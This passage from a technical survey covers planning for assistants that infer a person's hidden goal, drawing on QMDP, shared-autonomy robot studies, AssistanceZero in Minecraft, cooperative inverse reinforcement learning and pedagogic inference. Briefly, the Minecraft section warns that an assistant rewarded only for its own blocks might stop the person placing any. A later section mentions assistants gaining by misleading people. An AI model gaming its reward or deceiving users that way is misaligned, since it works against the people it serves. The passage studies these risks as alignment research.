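QMDP values waiting at 9.5 because it assumes the right drink will be known one turn later, when it can collect the full 10. Asking has the same assumed benefit but a larger penalty, so its value is lower. Waiting provides no new information, so the three values stay the same and QMDP waits forever, losing 0.5 each turn.

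If the person is walking, the same rule works fairly well. The assistant waits until the probability of one drink passes 0.975, which takes four consecutive steps to the left, and then fetches that drink. This is slower than it should be, but the assistant gets the evidence without having to seek it.

Fern and colleagues used QMDP in their assistants and observed that it often does nothing when the goal is unclear. This does little harm in their tasks, because the person keeps working and so reveals the goal. They suggest that a little look-ahead could handle actions such as asking questions. The planner would simulate a few turns, updating its belief after each, and apply QMDP only at the end. In the motionless kitchen, it would have to look five turns ahead to rate asking above waiting, because QMDP overestimates the best achievable value by 2.5 and each simulated wait reduces that error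 by only 0.5.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A person steering a robot with a joystick gives evidence of their goal almost constantly, so QMDP's weakness matters less. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) applied QMDP, which they call hindsight optimization, to a robot arm that moves partly on the person's commands and partly on its own. They compared it with methods that predict one goal before helping, which they call *predict-then-act*.

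The arm's planner treats each joystick movement as evidence about which object the person wants. It then picks the motion that most reduces the expected remaining effort across all the objects. If two objects lie ahead, moving forward helps with both, so the arm moves forward even when both are equally likely. If the arm's hand is directly between them, no motion helps with both, and the arm leaves the choice to the person. To keep the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second, the planner evaluates each motion as if the person were about to let go of the joystick and the arm would finish alone. This also means it doesn't need to predict the person's later commands accurately.

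As in CLIPS, only the person's actions count as evidence about their goal, so a robot that has started toward the cup doesn't take its own movement as a sign that the person wants the cup.

In the first experiment, ten people with robotics experience used the arm to grasp a canteen, a block and a glass. The predict-then-act method, called blending, added motion toward the most likely object once its confidence was high enough. With hindsight optimization, participants finished faster and moved the joystick less than with blending, but they felt less in control. They tended to prefer blending, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. One participant got faster with practice but disliked the feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own".

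The second task was harder. The person had to line up a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. Of the 23 people recruited, 22 provided usable data. Blending took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold and helped for only 31% of the session. Hindsight optimization started turning the fork and moving it toward the plate from the beginning, since every bite required those movements. Participants picked up the intended bite more often with hindsight optimization than with blending, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0498), and this time they preferred hindsight optimization. Early help is worth more when the task is tedious, and people seem more willing to give up some control for it.

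In *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016) tested a similar planner on a task where the robot had its own work to do. A person tied ribbons around four gift boxes while a robot stamped the tops. Each could work on the boxes in any order, but they got in each other's way if they worked on the same one, so the robot had to infer which box the person was reaching for and go to another.

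Twenty-eight people did the task with three versions of the robot. The POMDP version kept updating its belief and adjusting its motion. The predict-then-act version waited until one box reached a probability of 50%, chose a different box, and finished stamping it without checking again. The third version stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance.

| | POMDP with QMDP | Predict-then-act | Fixed order |
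|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision, out of 26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Time the robot needed (seconds) | 64.6 | 56.7 | 46.4 |
| Time until both had finished (seconds) | 65.9 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| Average rating in trials without a collision (out of 7) | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

A "collision" meant that the person's hand and the robot's were within 8 centimetres of each other. With predict-then-act, this happened 0.44% of the time on average, significantly more than zero. People stood idle for less time with the POMDP version than with the fixed order (0.46 seconds against 1.62), but Pellegrinelli and colleagues report no significant difference in idle time between the POMDP and predict-then-act. The POMDP robot was the slowest of the three. Once the analysis accounted for collisions, the type of planner had no effect on ratings.

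The experiment changed two things at once. Unlike the predict-then-act robot, the POMDP robot considered all the possible boxes and kept watching the person after it started to move. A pipeline that repeated its prediction several times a second and changed course when the prediction changed might also have avoided most of the collisions. The results are therefore good evidence for continuing to watch the person, but weaker evidence for planning with the whole belief.

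### Searching for help that is likely to be needed

In a whole household, even solving one MDP per goal can take too long, so *NOPA* searches for a single useful contribution instead. A neural network proposes goals that fit the changes in the household so far. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person would do next, and the system drops the goal if the person does something else. From the remaining predictions, it collects conditions that would become true along the way, such as "the plate is on the dining table" or "the person is holding a plate", and considers making each one true.

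The value of a contribution is mainly the probability that it will be needed multiplied by the number of steps it saves the person. The planner subtracts a penalty for the robot's effort and another for leaving things out of place. The second penalty also favors putting back an object that turns out not to be needed.

Suppose the person has picked up two forks. They clearly mean to lay a table, but it could be the dining table or the coffee table. The person would be holding the plates after ten steps and could have them on a table after twelve. The robot could hand them over in five steps or put them on the dining table in seven, so either action saves five steps if the person needs it. All the predictions include the person holding the plates, but only half of them end at the dining table. The robot therefore hands the plates over, because the expected saving is 5 steps, compared with 2.5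 for putting them on the dining table.

This handles the plates the same way the calculation above handled the kettle, and the designer doesn't have to identify the shared step in advance. But the value formula has no term for what the robot would learn, so it would assign no value to asking which table the person meant.

### How hard the exact problem is

Approximations are hard to avoid. Fern and colleagues proved that it is *PSPACE-complete* to decide whether any policy for a given hidden-goal MDP reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of turns. This means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case.

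Planning in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a deterministic effect, because the person's own choices can still be random. In an ordinary POMDP, making the effects deterministic reduces the problem from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle asks whether a formula such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ …" is true, where the rest of the formula is a list of conditions on the variables. In the assistance version, the person's hidden goal is one of these conditions. The person sets x₁, x₃ and so on by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets the variables in between. The assistant earns 1 if the hidden condition holds at the end. To be sure of earning 1, it must be able to satisfy every condition however the coins fall, which is possible exactly when the formula is true. A fast method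 for finding the best assistant would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly.

Fern and colleagues call such problems pathological because the person's coin tosses reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Real people usually move toward what they want, so their actions give evidence about the goal. The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every hidden-goal MDP, but good methods may still exist for the ones that builders are likely to meet.

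### A short-sighted rule with a guarantee

Fern and colleagues found such a method for assistants that only make suggestions. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant suggests one, such as opening a particular subfolder. If the suggestion would serve the person's goal, the person accepts it and saves some effort. If not, the person loses nothing by ignoring it. The person can also reach the goal alone.

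The assistant keeps a list of the goals that the person's actions have not yet ruled out, each with its starting probability. For each possible action, it adds up the probabilities of the goals for which that action would be acceptable. It then suggests the action with the highest total, without looking ahead.

An assistant that knew the goal would never have a suggestion rejected. For the short-sighted rule, the average number of rejections per episode is at most the *entropy* of the starting probabilities, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

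H = Σ_g P(g) log₂(1 / P(g))

The proof uses the fact that each rejection removes at least half of the probability remaining on the list. Suppose the assistant suggested action a and the person took action u instead.

- If a was acceptable for at least half of the remaining probability, the rejection rules out all those goals, because a person with any of them would have accepted.
- If a was acceptable for less than half, then so was u, because the assistant chose the action with the largest total. The goals still on the list must be ones for which u is acceptable, so they also make up less than half.

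After n rejections, the goals still on the list have at most 1/2ⁿ of the original probability. The true goal g is always on the list, so its starting probability P(g) can't exceed 1/2ⁿ, and n can't exceed log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging this limit over the possible goals gives the entropy.

The bound is 3 rejections for eight equally likely folders, and 1.75 for four folders with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The actual number can be lower. If the eight folders sit at the bottom of a tree that branches in two at each of three levels, every suggestion has an even chance of being right, and the average is 1.5 rejections. No assistant could do better in that tree, so the short-sighted rule is never far from the best possible result in the hardest cases.

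If the assistant starts with the wrong probabilities, the bound grows by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the assumed probabilities are from the true ones. Treating the four folders above as equally likely raises the bound from 1.75 to 2, and assigning their probabilities in reverse order raises it to about 2.6. If the assistant gives the true goal a probability of zero, the guarantee no longer holds. Equal probabilities are therefore a safe starting point. They limit the rejections in every episode, not just on average, to the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals, which means no more than seven rejections for 226 folders.

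The assumption that useless suggestions do no harm is reasonable for a shortcut at the edge of a screen, but not for an assistant that interrupts, moves objects, or uses up ingredients. People also don't always take a good suggestion.

### Tests with doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested their assistants with 12 computer science students in two simple computer games. In one, the player crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold and must open a door to leave each square, and the assistant can open one door in advance. In the other, the player cooks one of eight dishes, and the assistant can fetch, mix and heat ingredients but not pour them, because pouring is irreversible.

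They compared two ways of valuing each action: QMDP with a fixed human model, and *policy rollout*, which simulated the person finishing the task alone after the assistant's next action. They counted the player's actions and compared the total with the fewest a perfect player would need without help.

| Share of actions saved (%) | Doors | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 51 | 54 |
| Policy rollout | 55 | 64 |
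| Opening doors at random | 25 | – |
| Knowing the goal | 78 | – |

In the cooking game, QMDP tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others, while rollout stepped in earlier. This difference fits their assumptions about future help. QMDP assumes the assistant will help perfectly from the next turn onwards, which makes the estimated loss from waiting small. Rollout assumes the assistant won't help after the current turn, which would leave the person to do anything the assistant doesn't do now.

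In the door game with simulated players, searching three turns ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the cooking game, looking further ahead made no real difference. Neither game included questions, where looking ahead should help most. Some players also kept to a fixed route whatever the assistant did, contrary to the assumption behind the guarantee.

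The folder test used records of 810 times someone opened or saved a file, with a simulated user choosing among three suggested folders. Windows' default suggestions required 2.6 clicks on average. An existing system that made one prediction and never revised it required 1.37. Letting the assistant revise its suggestions after each click reduced this to 1.34, and also allowing for folders the user had never opened reduced it to 1.23. Most of the improvement over Windows thus came from a good first prediction, since updating a belief about the user's goal can save few clicks when one click corrects a mistake.

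### Assistance in Minecraft

The methods so far need a list of goals short enough to go through, or a network that proposes a few likely ones. Laidlaw and colleagues aimed to avoid using a list. In their task, a person builds a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can be empty or hold one of nine materials, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The goals are scaled-down copies of houses people designed in an earlier study, and the test houses don't appear in training.

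On each turn, the person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They can't talk. A change by either of them scores 1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away. This is an *assistance game*, a two-player game with one shared reward that depends on a goal only the person knows. Holding the person's policy fixed turns the game into an *assistance POMDP*, an ordinary POMDP for the assistant to solve.

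The short-sighted rule offers no useful guarantee here. For 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals, the bound would be about 1,300 rejections, several times the number of actions needed to build a house. A misplaced block also does harm because someone has to remove it. But the assistant can help a lot without knowing the whole plan. It can dig out a foundation once the person has marked the edges, or finish a roof whose slope is already clear.

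### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that tries out actions and makes those that lead to higher reward more likely. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it learned to do almost nothing when the plan was hidden.

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward. The shared score also depends on the person's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the next block is sometimes wrong and scores −1. Episodes last up to 1,500 turns, so the effect of one good action is hard to pick out. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks usually lowers the score, so the assistant learns to stop doing either and never acts enough to learn which guesses are good.

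Removing the network's memory of earlier turns raised the assistant's share of the finished house from 0% to about 2%. Rewarding this version only for the blocks it placed itself raised the share to 3.5%, and adding a training signal for placing the right blocks raised it to 7%. The researchers warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it may gain by preventing the person from placing any.

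### Separating prediction from action

*AssistanceZero* learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act on the prediction. It builds on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will score, so AssistanceZero's network has to predict both. It takes in the whole history of the episode and has four outputs:

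- the probability of choosing each assistant action, which tells the search where to look first
- the total reward to expect from this point on
- the probability of each material at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next

The third output is the assistant's belief about the goal. It gives separate probabilities for each position, so the network doesn't have to list every possible complete house.

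Each simulation starts from the present situation. The search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the history so far, Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried action a, π is the network's first output, N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, and N(h, a) is the number of those that chose a. The second term favors actions that have a high π and that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the weight of this term. The search then draws one of the person's likely actions from the fourth output, updates the simulated building and continues. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it uses the network's estimate of future reward and passes the total back along the path. After many simulations, it favors the action it has tried most often.

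The search scores simulated blocks according to the predicted house. If the network gives a position a 70% chance of being stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The search scores the assistant's own block using the assistant's belief from before the person acted, and the person's block using the belief updated after seeing that block. The person knows the plan, so their choice is evidence about it.

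This also distinguishes the search from QMDP. After each simulated action by the person, the network predicts the house again, so simulated futures contain only the information the assistant would have by then. Waiting has value only if the person is about to reveal something.

During training, the assistant plays many episodes with a simulated person. The researchers then adjust the network so that its first output matches the search's choices and the other three match what happened. The network's belief drifted toward whichever houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from earlier predictions. The assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18% without this penalty, and to zero without memory of earlier turns.

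### Which simulated person to train with

The assistant can only learn from the person it practises with, so the researchers compared eight human models. Two used reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, to learn to build houses as efficiently as possible. The PPO model approximates a Boltzmann-rational person. Three learned to imitate people, one from recordings of people building alone, one from recordings of people building with a human helper, and one from both. The last three used these imitation models to guide a tree search, a method called piKL that favors actions that are both human-like and useful. All the recordings came from five people and 18 episodes.

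| Human model | Prediction error on real people's actions (lower is better) | House finished after 5 minutes (%) | After 20 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97 | 100 |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 17 | 71 |
| Imitation plus search, all recordings | 1.98 | 44 | 91 |
| Real people | – | 42 | 95 |

The reward-driven models built far too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitation models predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated and left them slower than people. Adding search corrected their pace with little loss of accuracy.

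The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with imitation plus search did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-driven models did worst. This is a warning for developers who plan to use the Boltzmann formula because it needs no data, though Minecraft may be an especially hard case. People there can place hundreds of blocks in almost any order, and much of what a reward function leaves open depends on habit.

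### Results in simulation and with people

The researchers used two different simulated builders for their main comparisons, so the upper and lower halves of this table aren't directly comparable.

| Simulated builder | Assistant | House finished (%) | Builder's block actions | Share of the house built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
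| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| Imitation plus search | None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Imitation plus search | Autocomplete | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Imitation plus search | Imitating a human helper | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| Imitation plus search | AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

The autocomplete assistant predicts the builder's next action and takes it when it is confident, much as a coding tool completes a line. A second assistant starts from the same network and learns to copy an experienced player who helped without seeing the plan. Both assistants hardly ever acted, while AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house and saved the builder 66 actions.

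The search mattered only during training. When the researchers switched it off afterwards and let the network choose actions directly, the results in the upper half of the table stayed the same. The heavy computation can therefore be done before anyone uses the assistant, whereas the look-ahead in Fern and colleagues' door game runs during use.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human player, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra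 blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody had programmed it to do this, but breaking a block gives strong evidence about the person's plan, and the network had learned that the tops of walls are usually level.

The imitator learned from only nine recorded episodes of expert help, so its low score is weak evidence of how imitation would perform with plenty of data. The study also did not include a version trained with RLHF, which the researchers considered hard to apply to single moves in this game. They did not test the most natural pipeline, which predicts the most likely complete house and builds it. The results show that planning with a belief is workable at this scale, but not how much of the benefit comes from the belief and how much from the quality of the prediction.

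### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the same training could work for language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model would play the person, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests the finished program must pass, some of them hidden from the simulated person.

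An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, because its score would depend on the whole conversation rather than on how good one reply looks. It would gain less from misleading the person, because the judge would check the result against the true task. No experiment has tested this proposal, but it addresses the fault that Dai and colleagues found in GPT-5.4, which committed to a task too early. The Minecraft results suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on the simulated person. If a language model plays that person and states the goal more clearly than real users do, the assistant would learn to ask too few questions.

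## When the person is also reasoning about the machine

Suppose a person who wants coffee sees the assistant turning toward the tea. They take a large, obvious step to the right because they know the assistant is watching. If it had been turning toward the coffee, they would have walked normally. The step depends on what the person thinks the assistant believes, but the human model π(s, g, u) includes only the visible situation and the goal.

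Adding the assistant's belief to the visible state isn't enough, because the person also cares about what the assistant will do after seeing the step. As when two people lift a table together, each one's best plan depends on the other's. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the transition probabilities then change with the assistant's own plan, so the problem is no longer an ordinary POMDP.

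Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call people *literal* if they act only for the task and *pedagogic* if they choose actions partly to teach the machine. In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed but not whether walking on the grass is. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability falls to 1/3. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, which makes it a *pragmatic* robot, the probability falls to zero.

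### Planning for both players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, which a person and a machine play together. The starting state and the reward parameters θ are drawn at random from a distribution both players know, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both see the current state, choose an action and see what the other chose. They share a reward that depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

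Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal MDP is a special case of the game in which θ is a goal, except that it models the person as part of the environment, so the person has no reason to teach the assistant. In the game, the person receives more reward when the assistant understands them. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" in the game's original name to this incentive.

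Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of how reasoning about the robot changes what a person does. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would infer a strong preference for staples from that choice.

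| Person makes | Robot then makes | Value of the person's items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 to tell the robot that the preference is weak, and the team gains about 4. Under the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Someone working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to stop acting like experts working alone.

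They also simulated people steering a robot around a grid to show it which areas are valuable. An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, which teaches the robot little about the rest. A demonstrator who visited all the good areas taught it more, and across 500 random reward functions the robot did significantly better after such demonstrations. The robot was also easiest to teach when it assumed people were somewhat imperfect. If it assumes perfection, many different reward functions lead to the same path, so the person can't show it which one is right.

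To find the best pair of policies, the paper introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees everything the two players see except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the person a rule that assigns an action to every goal, such as "step left if you want tea and right if you want coffee". The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). Its belief about θ is also the assistant's belief, so the best policies depend only on the visible state and that belief.

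The coordinator combines the person's and the assistant's planning into one problem, but it has to choose from a very large number of joint instructions. If the person has |A_H| actions and there are |Θ| possible goals, there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules that assign the person an action for every goal, and the coordinator can combine each rule with any of the assistant's actions.

The coordinator's rule also assumes that the person can be programmed to follow it, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds that in an efficient solution, the person might simply transmit the reward parameters to the machine, after which both players could use ordinary reinforcement learning. In the kitchen, one cough could mean tea and two could mean coffee. This code solves the game only because the model assumes that the two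 sides can agree on it beforehand, whereas with real people, much of the problem is finding an efficient way to communicate a goal.

### A cheaper calculation

Malik and colleagues remove most of the instructions from the calculation. A planner working backwards from the end of the game considers complete plans for the assistant, each consisting of an action a now and a follow-up plan for everything the person might do. The person knows the goal as well as everything the assistant knows. For any such plan, the planner can therefore calculate how much each of the person's actions is worth to someone with goal g:

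Q(s, g, u) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, u, s′) × V(s′, g, follow-up plan after u)

V is the value of continuing with the follow-up plan. For each goal, the planner takes the person's best action u and ignores every rule that would have the person do anything else, so it only has to choose among the assistant's actions. The resulting policy is still optimal. The planner can also replace the best action with a Boltzmann choice, so the method doesn't require perfectly rational people.

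They tested this on a cooking game in which the person wants one of several recipes. At every step, each player can add an ingredient or do nothing, so with two ingredients each player has three possible actions.

| Recipes | Joint instructions per step | Standard method (seconds) | Malik and colleagues' method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 81 | 395 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 |
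| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 |

In one version with three ingredients, a sandwich needs one meat and two breads, and soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot starts by adding the meat. Under the best joint plan, a person who wants soup then adds a tomato, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have added a tomato. Adding bread would have been consistent with either recipe. In simulation, the joint plans always produced the right dish. When the simulated person acted as if alone and the robot interpreted their actions on that assumption, the pair failed up to half the time.

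These results depend on the person teaching the machine. In a test with four recipes, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the person taught, even when they made Boltzmann-style mistakes. When the person didn't teach, success fell to about 70% for a rational person and 40% for an erratic one. Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with real people, which they call very preliminary, and found some signs of teaching.

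### Beliefs about beliefs

An assistance game assumes that the person can work out exactly what the assistant believes, but real people often get this wrong. For example, someone may repeat an instruction because they wrongly think the assistant misheard it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) proposes the *interactive POMDP*, which can represent such a person because its hidden state includes the other agent's beliefs, preferences and way of choosing actions.

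The hidden state could include the other agent's beliefs about the planner's beliefs, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off this nesting at a fixed level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and each higher level models the levels below it. In the kitchen, a level-0 person walks normally, and a level-1 assistant infers the drink from that walk, much as in a hidden-goal MDP. A level-2 person exaggerates the walk to influence such an assistant, and a level-3 assistant recognizes the exaggeration as a signal.

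After each step, the planner has to update its beliefs about both the other agent's goal and what that agent believes. It does this by predicting what the other agent probably saw and how that agent would have changed its beliefs in response. The two agents don't need to share a reward or agree on a plan, so the framework also works for rivals.

In a two-player version of the tiger problem, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either player opens one. A planner that treats the other player as noise has to assume a fixed chance that the other player opens a door, such as 0.1 per door on every turn, so what it has heard becomes a less reliable guide to the tiger's location over time. A planner that models the other player's beliefs can predict when that player has heard enough to open a door. If it then hears a door creak, it can infer that the tiger has probably moved.

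The calculation takes a lot of computing power. If the planner considers up to M models at each of l levels, it has to solve on the order of Mˡ POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. The problem is undecidable over an unlimited horizon, as it is for ordinary POMDPs. An agent at any fixed level can also fail to predict a partner who reasons more deeply.

In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) extend particle filtering to nested beliefs, but they note that this sampling doesn't reduce the number of policies to consider. According to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), another method addresses the policies, but the size of the beliefs grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

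### When neither side sees everything

Both players may also have private information about the world. Suppose the assistant watches the kitchen through a camera that sometimes mistakes a left step for a right one. The person steps left but doesn't know what the camera reported, so they can't tell whether the assistant now thinks tea or coffee is the more likely goal, or whether to exaggerate the next step. The assistant doesn't know whether a normal second step means the person thinks the assistant has understood.

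When the person also reasons about the machine, planning becomes a *decentralized POMDP*, a cooperative problem in which each agent receives its own observations. The agents have no single shared belief, because each agent's probabilities depend on a history the other hasn't seen. To choose an action, an agent has to consider both its own belief about the goal and what the other agent will do, which depends on what the other has seen.

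The coordinator from the assistance game can still help in principle, but its instructions have to cover everything each agent might have observed. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, which is fixed, whereas here private information grows with every observation. If the camera gives one of two readings per step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of readings after ten steps, and a rule has to specify an action for each of them. With four available actions, the assistant has 4¹⁰²⁴ possible rules at that step alone.

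Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a proof that decentralized POMDPs are NEXP-complete, so they are believed to be harder than hidden-goal MDPs, which are PSPACE-complete. General methods take doubly exponential time. Garrido-Merchán describes an exact conversion to a single-agent MDP with a much larger, continuous state space, but the conversion requires known transition and observation models, so it is mainly a planning tool. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that the framework also requires someone to compute the joint solution centrally and give each agent its part, which works better for a team of robots than for a person in a kitchen.

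### An assistant that can't be corrected

These difficulties give builders good reason to keep assuming that people act only to get the task done. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show that this simpler assumption can leave the person unable to get what they want.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks. The first two blocks are stacked and fit both shapes. The person and then the robot each add one more block, either on top or at the side. The tall shape needs one block on top and one at the side, and the low shape needs both at the side. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

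| Person's block, then robot's | Reward if the goal is the tall shape | Reward if the goal is the low shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 0 | 2 |
| Side, top | 2 | 0 |
| Top, side | 2 | 0 |
| Top, top | 0 | −2 |

Suppose the person wants the low shape and places a block at the side. The robot reasons that a perfectly rational person who wanted the low shape would always do this, while one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, since both blocks have to go somewhere and the order doesn't matter. If b is the starting probability of the low shape, the new probability is

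b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

From b = 0.3, this gives 0.46. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If the person places their block on top instead, the robot rules out the low shape and adds a block at the side. Either way, the result is the tall shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. When b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half, and nothing the person can do in that step prevents the wrong structure. Raising the rationality parameter β doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality, and allowing for mistakes makes the side block even weaker evidence. Such a ceiling appears whenever every good action for one goal is also good for another.

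### One round of best responses

The remedy is for the robot to ask how a person would act if they expected to be interpreted in this way. It works through four imagined players:

- a person who acts only for the task
- a literal robot that interprets that person and usually, but not always, gives the best response
- a pedagogic person who chooses actions by how the literal robot would respond
- a pragmatic robot that interprets the pedagogic person, which is the robot that actually acts

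Take b = 0.3 and a literal robot with a rationality parameter of 1. After a block at the side, the literal robot only slightly favors the top, and adds a second side block with probability 0.46. After a block on top, it is sure of the tall shape, and makes the mistake of adding another on top with probability 0.12. The pedagogic person can then compare the expected rewards:

| Person's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
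|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.08 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put the block on top, because that action is less ambiguous. A block at the side therefore indicates that the person wants the low shape. If the pedagogic person is perfectly rational, the pragmatic robot becomes certain of the goal after one action, whatever probability it started with.

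The literal robot in this chain has to choose its actions a little randomly. If it always gave its best response, it would end up with the tall shape whatever the person did, so both of the person's options would be equally good and the pragmatic robot could learn nothing from the choice. The real person also has to choose fairly consistently. In the example above, a side block raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape from 0.3 to only 0.49 if the person's rationality parameter is 1, but to 0.66 if it is 2 and 0.93 if it is 5.

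The method reaches the best possible joint plan under two conditions. Each goal must have a best action that isn't also a pedagogic person's best action for another goal, and signaling the goal must not lower the reward the team could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start. When both conditions hold, all uncertainty vanishes after the next action, as QMDP assumes. The algorithm checks the conditions before relying on them, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

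Many tasks fail the check. The office-supplies example fails because it has infinitely many values of θ but only three actions, and because signalling a weak preference lowers the person's immediate reward. A Minecraft builder also can't show which of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses they want by placing one block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the case where an action narrows down the possible goals without identifying one.

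Their tests confirm the calculations but provide no evidence about people, because they involved no participants. They computed the two robots' beliefs in the block example for a range of starting probabilities and rationality parameters. As the assumed person became more rational, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approached 1.

### People who send no signal

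A pragmatic robot may see signals where there are none. If a person wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side, it will confidently build the low one. Milli and Dragan proved that this kind of mistake is never better than the opposite one, in any game with a shared reward. Their ranking, from best to worst, is:

1. a pedagogic person with a pragmatic robot
2. a pedagogic person with a literal robot
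3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a pragmatic robot

The ranking allows ties, and its proof takes three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because their teaching is meant to get the best result from that robot. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth. A robot that wrongly assumes people are literal therefore does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes they are teaching.

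The block example shows how much this can matter. Suppose people want the low shape as often as the robot initially expects, and everyone is perfectly rational.

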